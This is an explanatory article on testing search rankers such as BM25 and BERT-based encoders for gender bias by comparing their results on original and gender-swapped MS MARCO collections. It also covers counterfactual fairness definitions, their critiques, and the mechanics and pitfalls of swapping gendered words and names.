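# Testing search rankers for gender bias by comparing results from original and gender-swapped collections

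## How search rankers work and how text is marked as male or female

A search engine orders documents with a ranker, a model that estimates how relevant each document is to the user's query. In *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024), Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues tested rankers for gender bias by running the same queries over a set of web passages and over a copy with gendered words swapped, so that "he" became "she" and "son" became "daughter". They then measured how much the two orderings differed.

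*Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 118 queries that name no gender, such as "how to become CEO". A man and a woman who type this query presumably want the same advice. The dataset pairs the query with a passage about a study of what helps people reach the job. The passage comes in three versions, which differ only in whether they refer to men, women or "people".

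One question is whether the results a user sees discuss men and women about equally. Another is whether the ranker itself responds to gendered words, scoring the men's version of a passage higher or lower than the women's. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) uses the CEO query as an example of a search where changing the gender in otherwise identical text should not change the ranking. It exempts searches such as "ovarian cancer", where documents about women should come first.

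A balanced result list does not show that a ranker is indifferent to gender, meaning that its ordering does not depend on the gender a text expresses. Suppose nine in ten of the available passages about chief executives are about men. An indifferent ranker will return mostly passages about men, because of the imbalance in the documents. Another ranker might return five passages about men and five about women only because it moves the passages about women up the list.

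### BM25

A search system's collection is the set of documents it searches. These can be whole web pages, but in the experiments covered here they are short passages. The ranker scores each candidate for the query and sorts by score. Researchers usually look at the first ten results, roughly one page of web results.

The classic ranker is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, call it the starting point of many ranking systems, academic and commercial, and researchers still measure new systems against it, as in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025). Its score for a document $d$ and a query $q$ is

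$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over every term $t$ that occurs both in the query and in the document. The other symbols are:

- $N$, the number of documents in the collection
- $\mathrm{df}(t)$, the number of documents that contain $t$
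- $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$, the number of times $t$ occurs in $d$
- $l_d$, the length of $d$, and $L$, the average length of a document in the collection
- $k_1$ and $b$, two settings that the researcher chooses: $k_1$ governs how much repetition of a word adds, and $b$ how much a document's length counts

The first factor gives rarer words more weight. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word that occurs in 10,000 of them gets a weight of about 6.8 (with natural logarithms), and a word that occurs in a million gets about 2.1. So "ceo" will normally count for much more than "how".

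The second factor increases with each repetition of a word, but by less each time. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, set $k_1$ to 0.6 and $b$ to 0.8. With those values, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length gets a factor of 1. A second occurrence raises it to 1.23 and a third to 1.33, but it always stays below 1.6. In a passage twice the average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 0.77.

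BM25 scores a document using only the counts of the query's words, the rarity of those words and the length of the document. The word "men" is not in the query "how to become ceo", so it affects the score of the CEO passage only by adding one word to the passage's length. Replacing "men" with "women" therefore does not change the score.

BM25's formula has no term for gender, but it can still return very unbalanced results. Rekabsaz and Schedl give the example of the query "nurse", for which a ranker of this type returns a disproportionate amount of text about women. This happens because documents that contain "nurse" also tend to contain female words.

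### Cross-encoders and bi-encoders

BM25 gives a document no credit for matching a query's meaning in different words. Lin and colleagues imagine someone searching for a "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote of "star-crossed lovers". Neural rankers address this by turning text into lists of numbers (vectors) that reflect meaning as well as spelling. Most of the neural rankers in the gender-bias experiments build on BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, or on smaller related models.

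A cross-encoder takes the query and one document together as input. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, joined the query and a passage into a single input, ran BERT over it, and fed one of the resulting vectors to a small extra layer that outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. They did this separately for each passage and sorted the passages by probability. On their main benchmark, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.167 with BM25 to 0.365 with their method. This measure is the average, across queries, of one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results.

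A cross-encoder is slow because the network has to run afresh for every pair of texts. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that a related task, finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, takes about 50 million runs of BERT, or some 65 hours. Running a cross-encoder over millions of passages for each query is impractical, so in practice BM25 picks the candidates, often its top 1,000, and the cross-encoder only re-orders them.

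A bi-encoder avoids the problem by turning the query and each document into separate vectors. It scores a document by how closely the two vectors agree, using a measure such as the cosine of the angle between them. The system can compute the document vectors in advance. Reimers and Gurevych cut the 65 hours to about 5 seconds this way. A bi-encoder can therefore search a whole collection without BM25.

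In both designs, the network processes every word of the passage, whether or not the query contains it, although very long passages are cut off. This is how "star-crossed lovers" can match a search for a tragic love story, but it also means that "men" and "women" are included in the calculation. The networks start from language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, from which they pick up associations between words. Rekabsaz and Schedl mention "nurse" and "housekeeper", which are close to "she" and "woman" in such models.

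There is direct evidence that gendered wording affects scores, at least for bi-encoders. Chen and colleagues tested five bi-encoders on the *Grep-BiasIR* passages, whose versions differ only in gendered wording. They ran a model on one version of a passage, replaced its internal values piece by piece with those it had produced for another version, and checked which replacements changed the score. The gendered words already had an effect in the vectors that represent individual words, before the network's first layer. From there the effect passed mostly through a few attention heads (components that combine information from different words) in the last layers. The same heads also carried information about whether the passage matched the query's words, so it may be hard to remove the response to gender without damaging relevance.

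However, a small change in these single-passage scores moves a passage in the ranking only if a competitor has a close score. The choice of design also matters for tests on whole lists. A cross-encoder's response to gendered words can reorder the thousand passages that BM25 retrieved but cannot add one that BM25 left out, whereas a bi-encoder that searches the whole collection can retrieve any passage.

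### MS MARCO and the two query sets

Most work on this topic takes both its document collection and its queries from *MS MARCO*. To build it, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled about a million questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each question, they gathered passages from web documents that Bing had retrieved, which gave 8,841,823 passages from about 3.6 million documents. Human editors wrote answers and marked the passages they had used, and those marks now serve as the record of which passages are relevant. This record is incomplete because the editors did not have to mark every useful passage. Since every passage comes from a document that Bing had retrieved for a question, the collection is also not a random sample of the web.

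Rekabsaz and Schedl made the first of the two query sets, which later papers label QS1. They wanted non-gendered queries, meaning queries that refer to no specific gender, because a search for "who was the king of ancient rome" ought to return text about men. They ran a large set of MS MARCO queries through seven rankers. For each ranker, they took the 500 queries whose top ten results leaned most towards male words and the 500 that leaned most towards female words, which left 3,924 queries after they removed duplicates. Three crowd workers then sorted each query into one of four classes. The researchers used the class that most workers chose and dropped the queries on which all three disagreed.

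| Class | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-gendered | 1,765 | "what is a synonym for beautiful" |
| Male | 1,202 | "who was the king of ancient rome" |
| Female | 742 | "earliest pregnancy symptoms" |
| Other or multiple genders | 41 | "how long was shakespeare married to ann" |

Abolghasemi and colleagues give the size of QS1, the first row, as 1,756. They almost certainly switched the last two digits, since the original paper and later ones give 1,765.

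Rekabsaz and Schedl chose the queries by looking for skewed results first and considering the wording of each query afterwards. QS1 therefore over-represents queries whose results are full of gendered words, so a ranker's figures on it will not carry over to everyday searches, which may return much less gendered text.

To build QS2, a subset of QS1, Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, had two postdoctoral researchers with expertise in bias review the non-gendered queries again. The researchers checked that each query was non-gendered, then judged whether biased results for it would be "socially problematic", meaning that they could reinforce gender norms in an area where equality is still some way off, such as careers, health or politics. QS2 contains the 215 queries for which both researchers said yes. They include "how important is a governor?"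 and "when do babies start eating whole foods". The worry with the second is that results full of mothers would strengthen the idea that child care is women's work.

These are judgements, and other annotators would have made different ones. But if a ranker is biased, the bias would be hardest to dismiss on the QS2 set.

### Lists of gendered terms

Nearly all of this research counts gendered words to decide whether a passage is about men or women. Rekabsaz and Schedl used 32 words for each gender, such as "she", "woman" and "her" for female and "he", "man" and "him" for male. They found that every ranker's results leaned male, and that the neural rankers' results leaned further male than BM25's in 92 of 96 comparisons. A year later, Rekabsaz and colleagues used a different measure of balance and the QS2 queries, and found instead that BM25's results were less balanced than those of every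 neural ranker they tried.

The 2021 paper also lengthened the lists to 158 terms per gender, mainly by adding first names. The names come from United States birth records, and a name qualifies if at least 75% of the babies who received it were of one sex. So up to a quarter of the people with a given name on the female list may be male. Abolghasemi and colleagues took their gendered terms from this paper.

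Word counts are a crude guide to what a passage is about. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clinical note about a nine-year-old boy who arrives with "his mother", who has trouble managing "her sons's hair". That makes two male words and two female ones, so the passage counts as neutral even though the patient is male.

They also checked a neutrality score based on such counts against human labels. On 893 MS MARCO passages, the score matched the human labels 78% of the time on whether a passage was neutral. People had labeled 71% of the passages neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have done nearly as well. On *Grep-BiasIR*, where two thirds of the passages are gendered by design, the score was right 57% of the time, which is worse than always answering "gendered".

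Part of the trouble may come from how the score uses the lists. Rekabsaz and colleagues, who devised the score, treat a passage with only one listed term as neutral to keep out noise, but this rule would misjudge short texts with a single "he". In a test that replaces the listed terms, misjudging a whole passage matters less than missing a word, because a gendered word that is not on the list is left unchanged.

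The word lists also cover only two genders. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that this leaves out much of what gender means and defend it on practical grounds. Krieg and colleagues, who made the same choice, point out that English has few words that mark any other gender. A passage about a non-binary person who goes by "they" may contain no listed term at all, and would then get the same score as a passage that isn't about people.

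## What counterfactual fairness asks of a ranker

The idea behind the swapped collection comes from research on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. But a ranker orders passages, and it is unclear what it means for a passage to belong to a demographic group.

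### The 2017 definition

Call the person's protected attribute $A$. This is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which the decision must not discriminate. $X$ stands for everything else on record about the person and $\hat{Y}$ for the algorithm's prediction. $U$ stands for background facts, such as talent, which are not on record and which nothing else in the model causes. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for any person whose attribute is $a$ and whose other recorded details are $x$,

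$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid a,x)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid a,x)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take.

The expression $\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)$ means the prediction the person would have received if their attribute had been $a'$ and their background facts had stayed the same. The left side is the probability of prediction $y$ for the person as they are, and the right side is its probability for the same person with the attribute changed. The definition therefore compares a woman with the man she would have been, rather than with another man who has the same CV.

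Nobody can observe the man she would have been, so working out the right side takes a causal model: a set of equations that give the value of each variable from its causes. Kusner and colleagues use the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background facts from what is on record about the person.
2. Action: set the attribute to its new value.
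3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on the attribute, using the background facts from step 1.

A small hiring example shows what this involves. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, invented a moving company that ranks job applicants by a qualification score. Without race, which their version also includes, the model is

$$X=G+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=0.8X+0.12G+\varepsilon_Y$$

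Here $G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, $X$ is the ability to lift weights, $Y$ is the qualification score, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are the applicant's background facts.

For a woman with a lifting ability of 0.5 and a score of 0.60, abduction gives $\varepsilon_X=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_Y=0.60-0.8\times0.5=0.20$. The action step sets $G$ to 1. In the prediction step, her lifting ability becomes 1.5 and her score becomes $0.8\times1.5+0.12+0.20=1.52$.

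Someone whose gender changed but whose lifting ability stayed at 0.5 would score only 0.72. Most of the difference between 0.60 and 1.52 comes through lifting ability, which depends on gender in this model. Changing an attribute therefore means also changing whatever it causes. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) likewise argues that because gender influences job opportunities, a loan applicant's counterpart of another gender would probably differ in more than gender.

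Deleting gender from the application form therefore doesn't make a decision fair in this sense. If the company ranked applicants by lifting ability alone, it would give this woman a score of 0.5 in the actual world and 1.5 in the counterfactual one, even though it never looked at gender. If it ranked by $\varepsilon_X$ instead, which is lifting ability relative to what the model predicts for the applicant's gender, she would get 0.5 in both.

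Kusner and colleagues call the policy of leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness", and they show how it fails with a car insurance example. Drivers of one race are more likely to own red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, and they do have more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by color will then overcharge drivers of that race, even without using race in its formula. Adding race to the formula fixes this. If car color is $X=\alpha A+\beta U$ and the accident rate is $Y=\gamma U$, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggressive driving, a regression on both color and race gives the prediction $\frac{\gamma}{\beta}X-\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A$. This equals $\gamma U$, which does not depend on race.

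Counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that data cannot fully check. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when researchers can experiment on every variable. Their main demonstration used records of 21,790 American law students and assumed that a hidden quantity, "knowledge", influenced each student's grades and test scores. Predicting first-year grades from that quantity alone gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the prediction is fair only if the assumed causal model is right.

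### Rankings of people

Yang and colleagues extended the definition to rankings. If $\hat{\tau}$ is the position that the ranking gives a person, the ranking is counterfactually fair when

$$P(\hat{\tau}(Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U))=k\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat{\tau}(Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U))=k\mid X=x,A=a)$$

for every position $k$. In words, a person must have the same chance of coming first, second or tenth whichever group they belong to. To produce such a ranking, Yang and colleagues recompute everyone's score as though they all belonged to one group, and then sort.

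A man also applies to the moving company. He has a lifting ability of 1.2 and a score of 1.18, and his background terms are 0.2 and 0.10. On the original scores, he ranks well ahead of the woman, who has 0.60. If we recompute his values as if he were a woman, his lifting ability drops to 0.2 and his score to 0.26, so he ranks behind her.

A moving company might object that its staff need to lift things. Yang and colleagues allow for this by calling a variable "resolving", and leaving it unchanged, if it is a legitimate basis for the decision even though gender affects it. The man then keeps his lifting ability of 1.2, his recomputed score is 1.06, and he stays ahead. The equations are the same either way, so who gets the job depends on whether lifting ability is judged a legitimate basis for hiring. That is a value judgment, which no causal model can supply.

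Rankings also raise a difficulty that single predictions do not, because one applicant's position depends on everyone else's score. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it was never a guide for predictions that use information from several people at once. Yang and colleagues address the difficulty by making every score fair before sorting.

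Silva mainly disputes the claim that the causal model is unnecessary. Demographic parity, an older requirement, requires only that predictions have the same distribution for men and women. Rosenblatt and Witter argued in 2023 that it is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. That would be convenient, because anyone can check parity from ordinary data.

In a rough version of Silva's counterexample, each applicant has a test score and a score they would have got as the other gender, and both follow bell curves. The employer grades each applicant relative to the average and spread of their own gender, so the grades have the same distribution for men and women, and parity holds. Whether a particular woman would have got the same grade as a man depends on how strongly a person's two scores are correlated, and no dataset contains both scores for anyone. Her grade is counterfactually fair if the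 scores have a perfect positive correlation, but if they are unrelated, a woman graded at the top of her group might have got a mediocre grade as a man.

This seems to show that counterfactual fairness and parity are not equivalent in general. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest kind of model, and that parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions. The moving company example is such a case, because its model gives each applicant one $\varepsilon_X$ that is the same in both worlds.

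The ranked items don't have to be people. Yang and colleagues also reordered 51 American computer science departments, treating size and location as the protected attributes. In principle, someone could do the same for passages with a gender, but they would have to know each passage's gender and write equations for how it affects the rest of the text.

### Swapping words

With text there is a shortcut. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that detect toxic comments on internet forums. One such classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. To measure the problem, they defined counterfactual token fairness, where a token is a unit of text, usually a word. Start with a list of identity words, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of texts that result from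 exchanging such words in a text $x$. A classifier $f$ is fair up to a margin $\epsilon$ if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x'\in\Phi(x)$$

Nobody has to infer background facts or guess what an identity causes. The missing test score is no longer a problem either, because the swapped text exists and the classifier can score it. Garg and colleagues still say that their definition "implicitly defines a simple causal model". In that model, identity affects only the listed words.

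In the hiring example, this corresponds to the woman's score of 0.72 rather than 1.52, since only her gender changes. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* points out that ignoring the connections between a person's features in this way would make counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, an older requirement that similar people get similar predictions.

A classifier can satisfy the word-swap definition by ignoring the listed words. Garg and colleagues tried this by replacing every identity word with the same placeholder. They note that this guarantees counterfactual token fairness, but that the classifier may still discriminate through other words associated with the identity. This is fairness through unawareness again. The 2017 definition was partly a response to that approach and rules it out, but the word-swap definition allows it despite inheriting the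 name "counterfactual fairness".

Abolghasemi and colleagues apply the word swap to rankers. They describe their test as related to counterfactual fairness, which they take to require that "the same outcome should be achieved in the real world" and in a "term-based counterfactual world". The outcome here is the list of results. If $R(q,C)$ is the list that a ranker returns for query $q$ from collection $C$, and $C'$ is the swapped collection, then the requirement is

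$$R(q,C)=R(q,C')$$

where a passage and its swapped version count as the same item. In practice the researchers measure how far the lists differ, rather than whether they differ at all.

| Version | What changes | What changes along with it | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | A person's protected attribute | Everything the attribute causes | The probability of each prediction |
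| Yang and colleagues | A ranked person's protected attribute | Everything it causes, except resolving variables | The probability of each position |
| Garg and colleagues | Identity words in one text | Nothing | The classifier's score, within a margin |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | Gendered terms throughout a collection | Nothing | The list of results |

### From an unchanged ranking to a fair ranker

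Suppose a ranker passes the test perfectly, so that every query gets the same list from both collections. Four more premises are needed to conclude that the ranker is fair to men and women:

1. Swapping the listed words amounts to changing the gender that a passage expresses.
2. Gender makes no difference to which passages best answer the query.
3. If gender makes no such difference, a fair ranker returns the same list.
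4. A passage has a gender in the sense that the fairness idea needs, so that somebody suffers an unfairness when the passage moves.

Word lists capture pronouns and first names, but gender shows up in a text in other ways. Garg and colleagues give an example from religion, where the natural counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", which requires changing more than one word. Similarly, swapping the gendered words in a passage about a man's naval career in the 1940s yields a woman with exactly the same career, whereas a real woman's record from those years would probably read quite differently. A ranker could ignore every listed word and still respond to such differences. The swap cannot reveal that response, although it would count under the 2017 definition.

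The premise about relevance is the reason for using non-gendered queries. It can still fail, because some queries that name no gender, such as certain medical questions, have answers that properly concern one sex. Garg and colleagues call pairs of texts that deserve different scores "asymmetric". For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier should score them differently. As a partial remedy, they concentrated on comments that human raters had found non-toxic, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs. Choosing non-gendered queries serves the same purpose in tests of rankers, and how well it works depends on the annotators' judgment.

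Returning the same list is an easy requirement to meet. A ranker that ignored the query and sorted passages by the date they entered the collection would meet it. Silva similarly points out that a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair. An unchanged list also does nothing about an imbalance in the collection, and someone who thinks a fair ranker should correct for that will reject the premise.

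Some rankers that correct for gender imbalance would still pass. A ranker that always adds points for female words fails, because after the swap it adds the points to different passages. But a ranker that adds points for whichever gender is scarcer among the candidates passes. The swap changes which gender is scarcer, but the same passages get the points, so the list does not change. An unchanged list is therefore evidence that a ranker treats the two genders symmetrically, which is a slightly weaker property than ignoring gender.

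The premise that a passage has a gender is the hardest to defend, because fairness is owed to people. If a passage drops five places because it contains the word "she", it is unclear who has been treated unfairly.

The person a passage is about has the strongest claim to fair treatment. If a lawyer's profile ranks lower than an identical profile of a man would, she loses readers and perhaps clients because she is a woman, which is close to the hiring case. But many passages are not about a particular person. If a passage about what helps women become chief executives drops in the ranking, at most women as a group get a little less attention.

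Authors also lose readers when a ranker places their passages lower. But swapping the gendered words in a passage doesn't change the author's gender, which may differ from that of the people described. A ranker could therefore push down everything women write and still pass the test, if it identified their work by something other than the words on the swap list.

Searchers also get a worse list if a pronoun moves a better answer down. This harms everyone who types the query, regardless of gender, so it looks more like poor quality than unequal treatment. A woman who searches for how to become a CEO and finds only men may well be discouraged, but that harm comes from the gender balance of the list, and a ranker that ignores gender entirely can cause it.

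The test therefore fits the original idea best when each passage stands for a person, as in a search for lawyers or job candidates. For most other searches, it measures a property of the ranker that could contribute to unfair treatment, but does not show that anyone has been treated unfairly.

### The objection that gender is not a switch

Social scientists have long tested employers in a similar way. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (as recounted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). In such experiments, called audit or correspondence studies, researchers change a name, keep the rest of the text and compare the outcomes. The swapped collection has the same structure,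 so criticism of these studies is likely to apply to it.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) criticizes the counterfactual approach, arguing that race cannot be separated from the rest of a person, so candidates of different races with identical credentials are not really identical. Because of segregation, an employer may assume that a Black applicant's high school diploma comes from a worse school than a white applicant's. A researcher who changes the applicant's race therefore also changes what the diploma tells the employer. Kohler-Hausmann still considers audit studies valuable. On this account, though, they reveal discrimination only because people already judge that the two candidates deserve the same response, given what the groups are and how society treats them.

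The article is mainly about race, but Kohler-Hausmann applies the analysis, with modifications, to sex. It is also easy to apply to passages. "He left work at five every day to collect the children" describes the same behavior as the sentence with "she", but many readers would take it as praise when it is about a man and as routine when it is about a woman.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to the kind of causal model that Kusner and colleagues use. These models assume modularity, meaning that one can change one cause-and-effect link without changing the others. In their example, it makes little sense to isolate the effect of being Catholic from the effects of Sunday Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection, because those things are part of what Catholicism is.

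Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works the same way. In a famous case they discuss from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department, which treats the choice as a separate effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that associations such as mathematics being a male subject are part of the social meaning of being a man or a woman, and that if enough of them are removed, what remains is no longer sex as a social category.

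Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise the further problem of which alternative world to consider. A counterfactual claim is about worlds similar to the actual one, but similarity is vague, and different choices can lead to opposite verdicts. For a passage about a male executive, the nearest alternative could be one where only the pronouns differ, or one where his career has also taken the course a woman's would have. They find no neutral way to decide, and they recommend that designers state and defend their choices.

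The swapped-collection test can be defended against these objections because it does not assume that gender is a detachable trait. Garg and colleagues point out that they change only the words in a text, not people's identities. A tester can check whether any ranker's list changes when "he" becomes "she" without settling what gender is.

Under this reply, the answer is about words, so a conclusion about gender requires something like the account in Weinberger (2023), *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. Weinberger defends the résumé experiments by saying that they manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself, and that they are informative because the name is a reliable signal. In a passage about one person, "she" is about as reliable as a signal of gender can be. First names are less reliable because the lists include some that both sexes use.

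Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that replacing race with perceived race doesn't solve the problem. Seeing someone as Black or white often means seeing other things about them differently too, so the two perceptions can't be separated. Neural rankers have a similar problem, since changing a pronoun can change how the network represents the words around it. The finding that the score changed still holds, but it is harder to tell whether the ranker penalized a gender or represented the passage differently in a way that a reasonable person might accept.

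Mossé and colleagues offer what may be the most useful way to think about gender as a cause. They treat race or gender as a summary of more specific features, much as "red" is a summary of crimson and scarlet. On this view, asking what gender causes makes sense, but changing someone's gender always means changing some of those features, and the researcher has to say which ones. In a swapped collection, the list of gendered terms specifies those features, and critics can dispute it term by term.

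Their approach also suggests checking that swapping crimson for blue has about the same effect as swapping scarlet for blue, since otherwise "red" is not a good summary of the two. If exchanging pronouns reordered a ranker's results while exchanging first names barely changed them, reporting a single effect of gender on that ranker would be misleading, because pronouns and names would have different effects.

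## Making the gender-swapped collection

Abolghasemi and colleagues built the gender-swapped collection using a procedure that other researchers had developed for training data, to stop language systems from learning, for example, that doctors are men. Swaps must be more accurate in a test than in training data, because any mistake in the swapped text can change a passage's rank.

### From training data to a test

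In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a second copy of every training text with the gendered words reversed and the correct answer unchanged. They worked partly on systems that decide which words in a text refer to the same person. Such a system might link "doctor" to "he" more readily than to "she". Augmentation makes "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she" equally common in the training data. In one system, this cut the average gap between the scores for the two pronouns by 66% without any loss of accuracy.

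Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, objected to doubling the text collection because almost every word then occurs an even number of times, and there are too few distinct words for the total length. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), swaps each document with a probability of one half and leaves the rest unchanged, so the collection stays the same size. They swap whole documents so that "he" doesn't turn into "she" halfway through a story.

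CDS normally swaps the gendered terms in a random half of the documents, which is enough to balance training data. Abolghasemi and colleagues use the same name but swap the terms in every document. In a test, swapping only half would leave the other half identical in both collections. They leave the queries unchanged and do not retrain the ranker, although a bi-encoder has to compute new vectors for the swapped passages.

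The swap covers the whole collection, so it also changes the passages that each passage is ranked against. For example, a passage about a man that was ranked against one about a woman becomes a passage about a woman ranked against one about a man.

Mistakes also matter more when testing a ranker than in training data, where one garbled sentence among millions does little harm. The ranker scores both the original sentence and the garbled one, and the researcher attributes any difference in scores to gender.

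### Pairing words and names

The procedure starts from a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen", and replaces each word with its partner. Pronouns need an extra rule, because "her" corresponds to "him" in "I met her" and to "his" in "her car". Lu and colleagues resolve this with part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, so "her teacher was proud of her" correctly becomes "his teacher was proud of him". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based tool that got this wrong, changing "kiss her friends cheek" to "kiss him friends cheek".

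Swapping in the other direction has a similar problem, since "his" becomes "her" before a noun but "hers" on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of fixed pairs.

Names are harder to swap. Lu and colleagues left them unchanged, along with any gendered word that referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". Hall Maudslay and colleagues pointed out that if a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the "he" stays in both the original and the swapped copy, which strengthens the association between men and executives. In a test of rankers, the same rule would leave many passages about named people unchanged.

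They therefore paired the names as well, using United States birth records and the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender. Paired names should match in two respects:

- **Frequency.** If the common name James became the rare name Sybil, Sybil would turn up wherever James used to and would simply take over its male associations.
- **Gender-specificity.** Taylor is a name for both sexes. If John became Taylor, the swap would barely change the gender, and some men named Taylor would become John.

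To combine the two, they treat each name as a point. One coordinate, $p$, is the number of people of the name's more common gender who have it, and the other, $s$, is the number of people of the other gender. The distance between a male name $m$ and a female name $f$ is

$$d(m,f)=\sqrt{(p_m-p_f)^2+(s_m-s_f)^2}$$

A standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, then finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

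This example uses four names with invented counts, in thousands: John (100 men, 1 woman), Casey (60 men, 40 women), Mary (95 women, 1 man) and Taylor (65 women, 45 men). Pairing John with Mary and Casey with Taylor gives distances of 5 and about 7, a total of about 12. Pairing John with Taylor and Casey with Mary gives a total of about 109, so the algorithm uses the first pairing.

This rule ignores everything else a name suggests, such as ethnicity or age. A swap could turn a typically Black man's name into a typically white woman's name, and a ranker might respond to the change in implied race. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, avoids this by drawing the new name from the same racial group.

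Abolghasemi and colleagues cite Hall Maudslay and colleagues for this step but take their names from the much shorter lists of Rekabsaz and colleagues. Any name outside those lists stays the same while the pronouns around it change. Abolghasemi and colleagues acknowledge that they made only one swapped collection. Making several, with different name pairs, would show whether it matters if John becomes Elizabeth or Mary.

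### A worked example

Here is an invented passage that might answer the query "how to open a bakery":

> Rose Turner opened her first bakery in Charlotte in 1998. Her brother Mark, who has a master's degree in finance, lent her the money. The building is his, but the recipes are hers. They learned to bake from their grandmother, who sold pies from her kitchen.

The swap involves these decisions (the name pairs are invented too):

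| Original | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Carl | Here it is a person's name and not a flower |
| Turner | no change | Surnames have no gender |
| her (bakery, brother, kitchen) | his | It comes before a noun and shows possession |
| Charlotte | no change | Here it is a city |
| brother, grandmother | sister, grandfather | Both are on the list of pairs |
| Mark | Helen | Here it is a person's name and not a stain or a grade |
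| master's | no change | The word can mean a man, but here it is a degree |
| (lent) her | him | It is the object of the verb |
| (is) his | hers | It stands alone |
| hers | his | It has only one counterpart |
| they, their | no change | They have no gender |

The result is:

> Carl Turner opened his first bakery in Charlotte in 1998. His sister Helen, who has a master's degree in finance, lent him the money. The building is hers, but the recipes are his. They learned to bake from their grandfather, who sold pies from his kitchen.

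The original has seven female terms and three male ones, and the new version has the reverse. Each replacement swaps one word for another, so the passage's length doesn't change. BM25 gives both versions the same score for this query.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues use named entity recognition, which labels words that refer to people, places or organizations, to tell whether Rose, Charlotte and Mark are people's names. Neither these labels nor part-of-speech tags can show whether "master's" refers to a degree or a man, because it is a noun in both senses. A swap without these checks might produce "Rose Turner opened his first bakery in Frank" and give the sister, still called Mark, a "mistress's degree".

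### Words that the lists get wrong

Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, found such mistakes when they ran Hall Maudslay and colleagues' procedure on short professional biographies. It changed one graduate's bachelor's and master's degrees into a "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The word list lacked "himself" and "herself", so another swapped biography described a man "teaching herself some Python".

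In another biography, every "he" became "she" but the name Mark stayed. Tokpo and Calders say this happened because the name is not on the list. However, Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention Mark as a name they handle, so the program that recognizes names may have failed instead.

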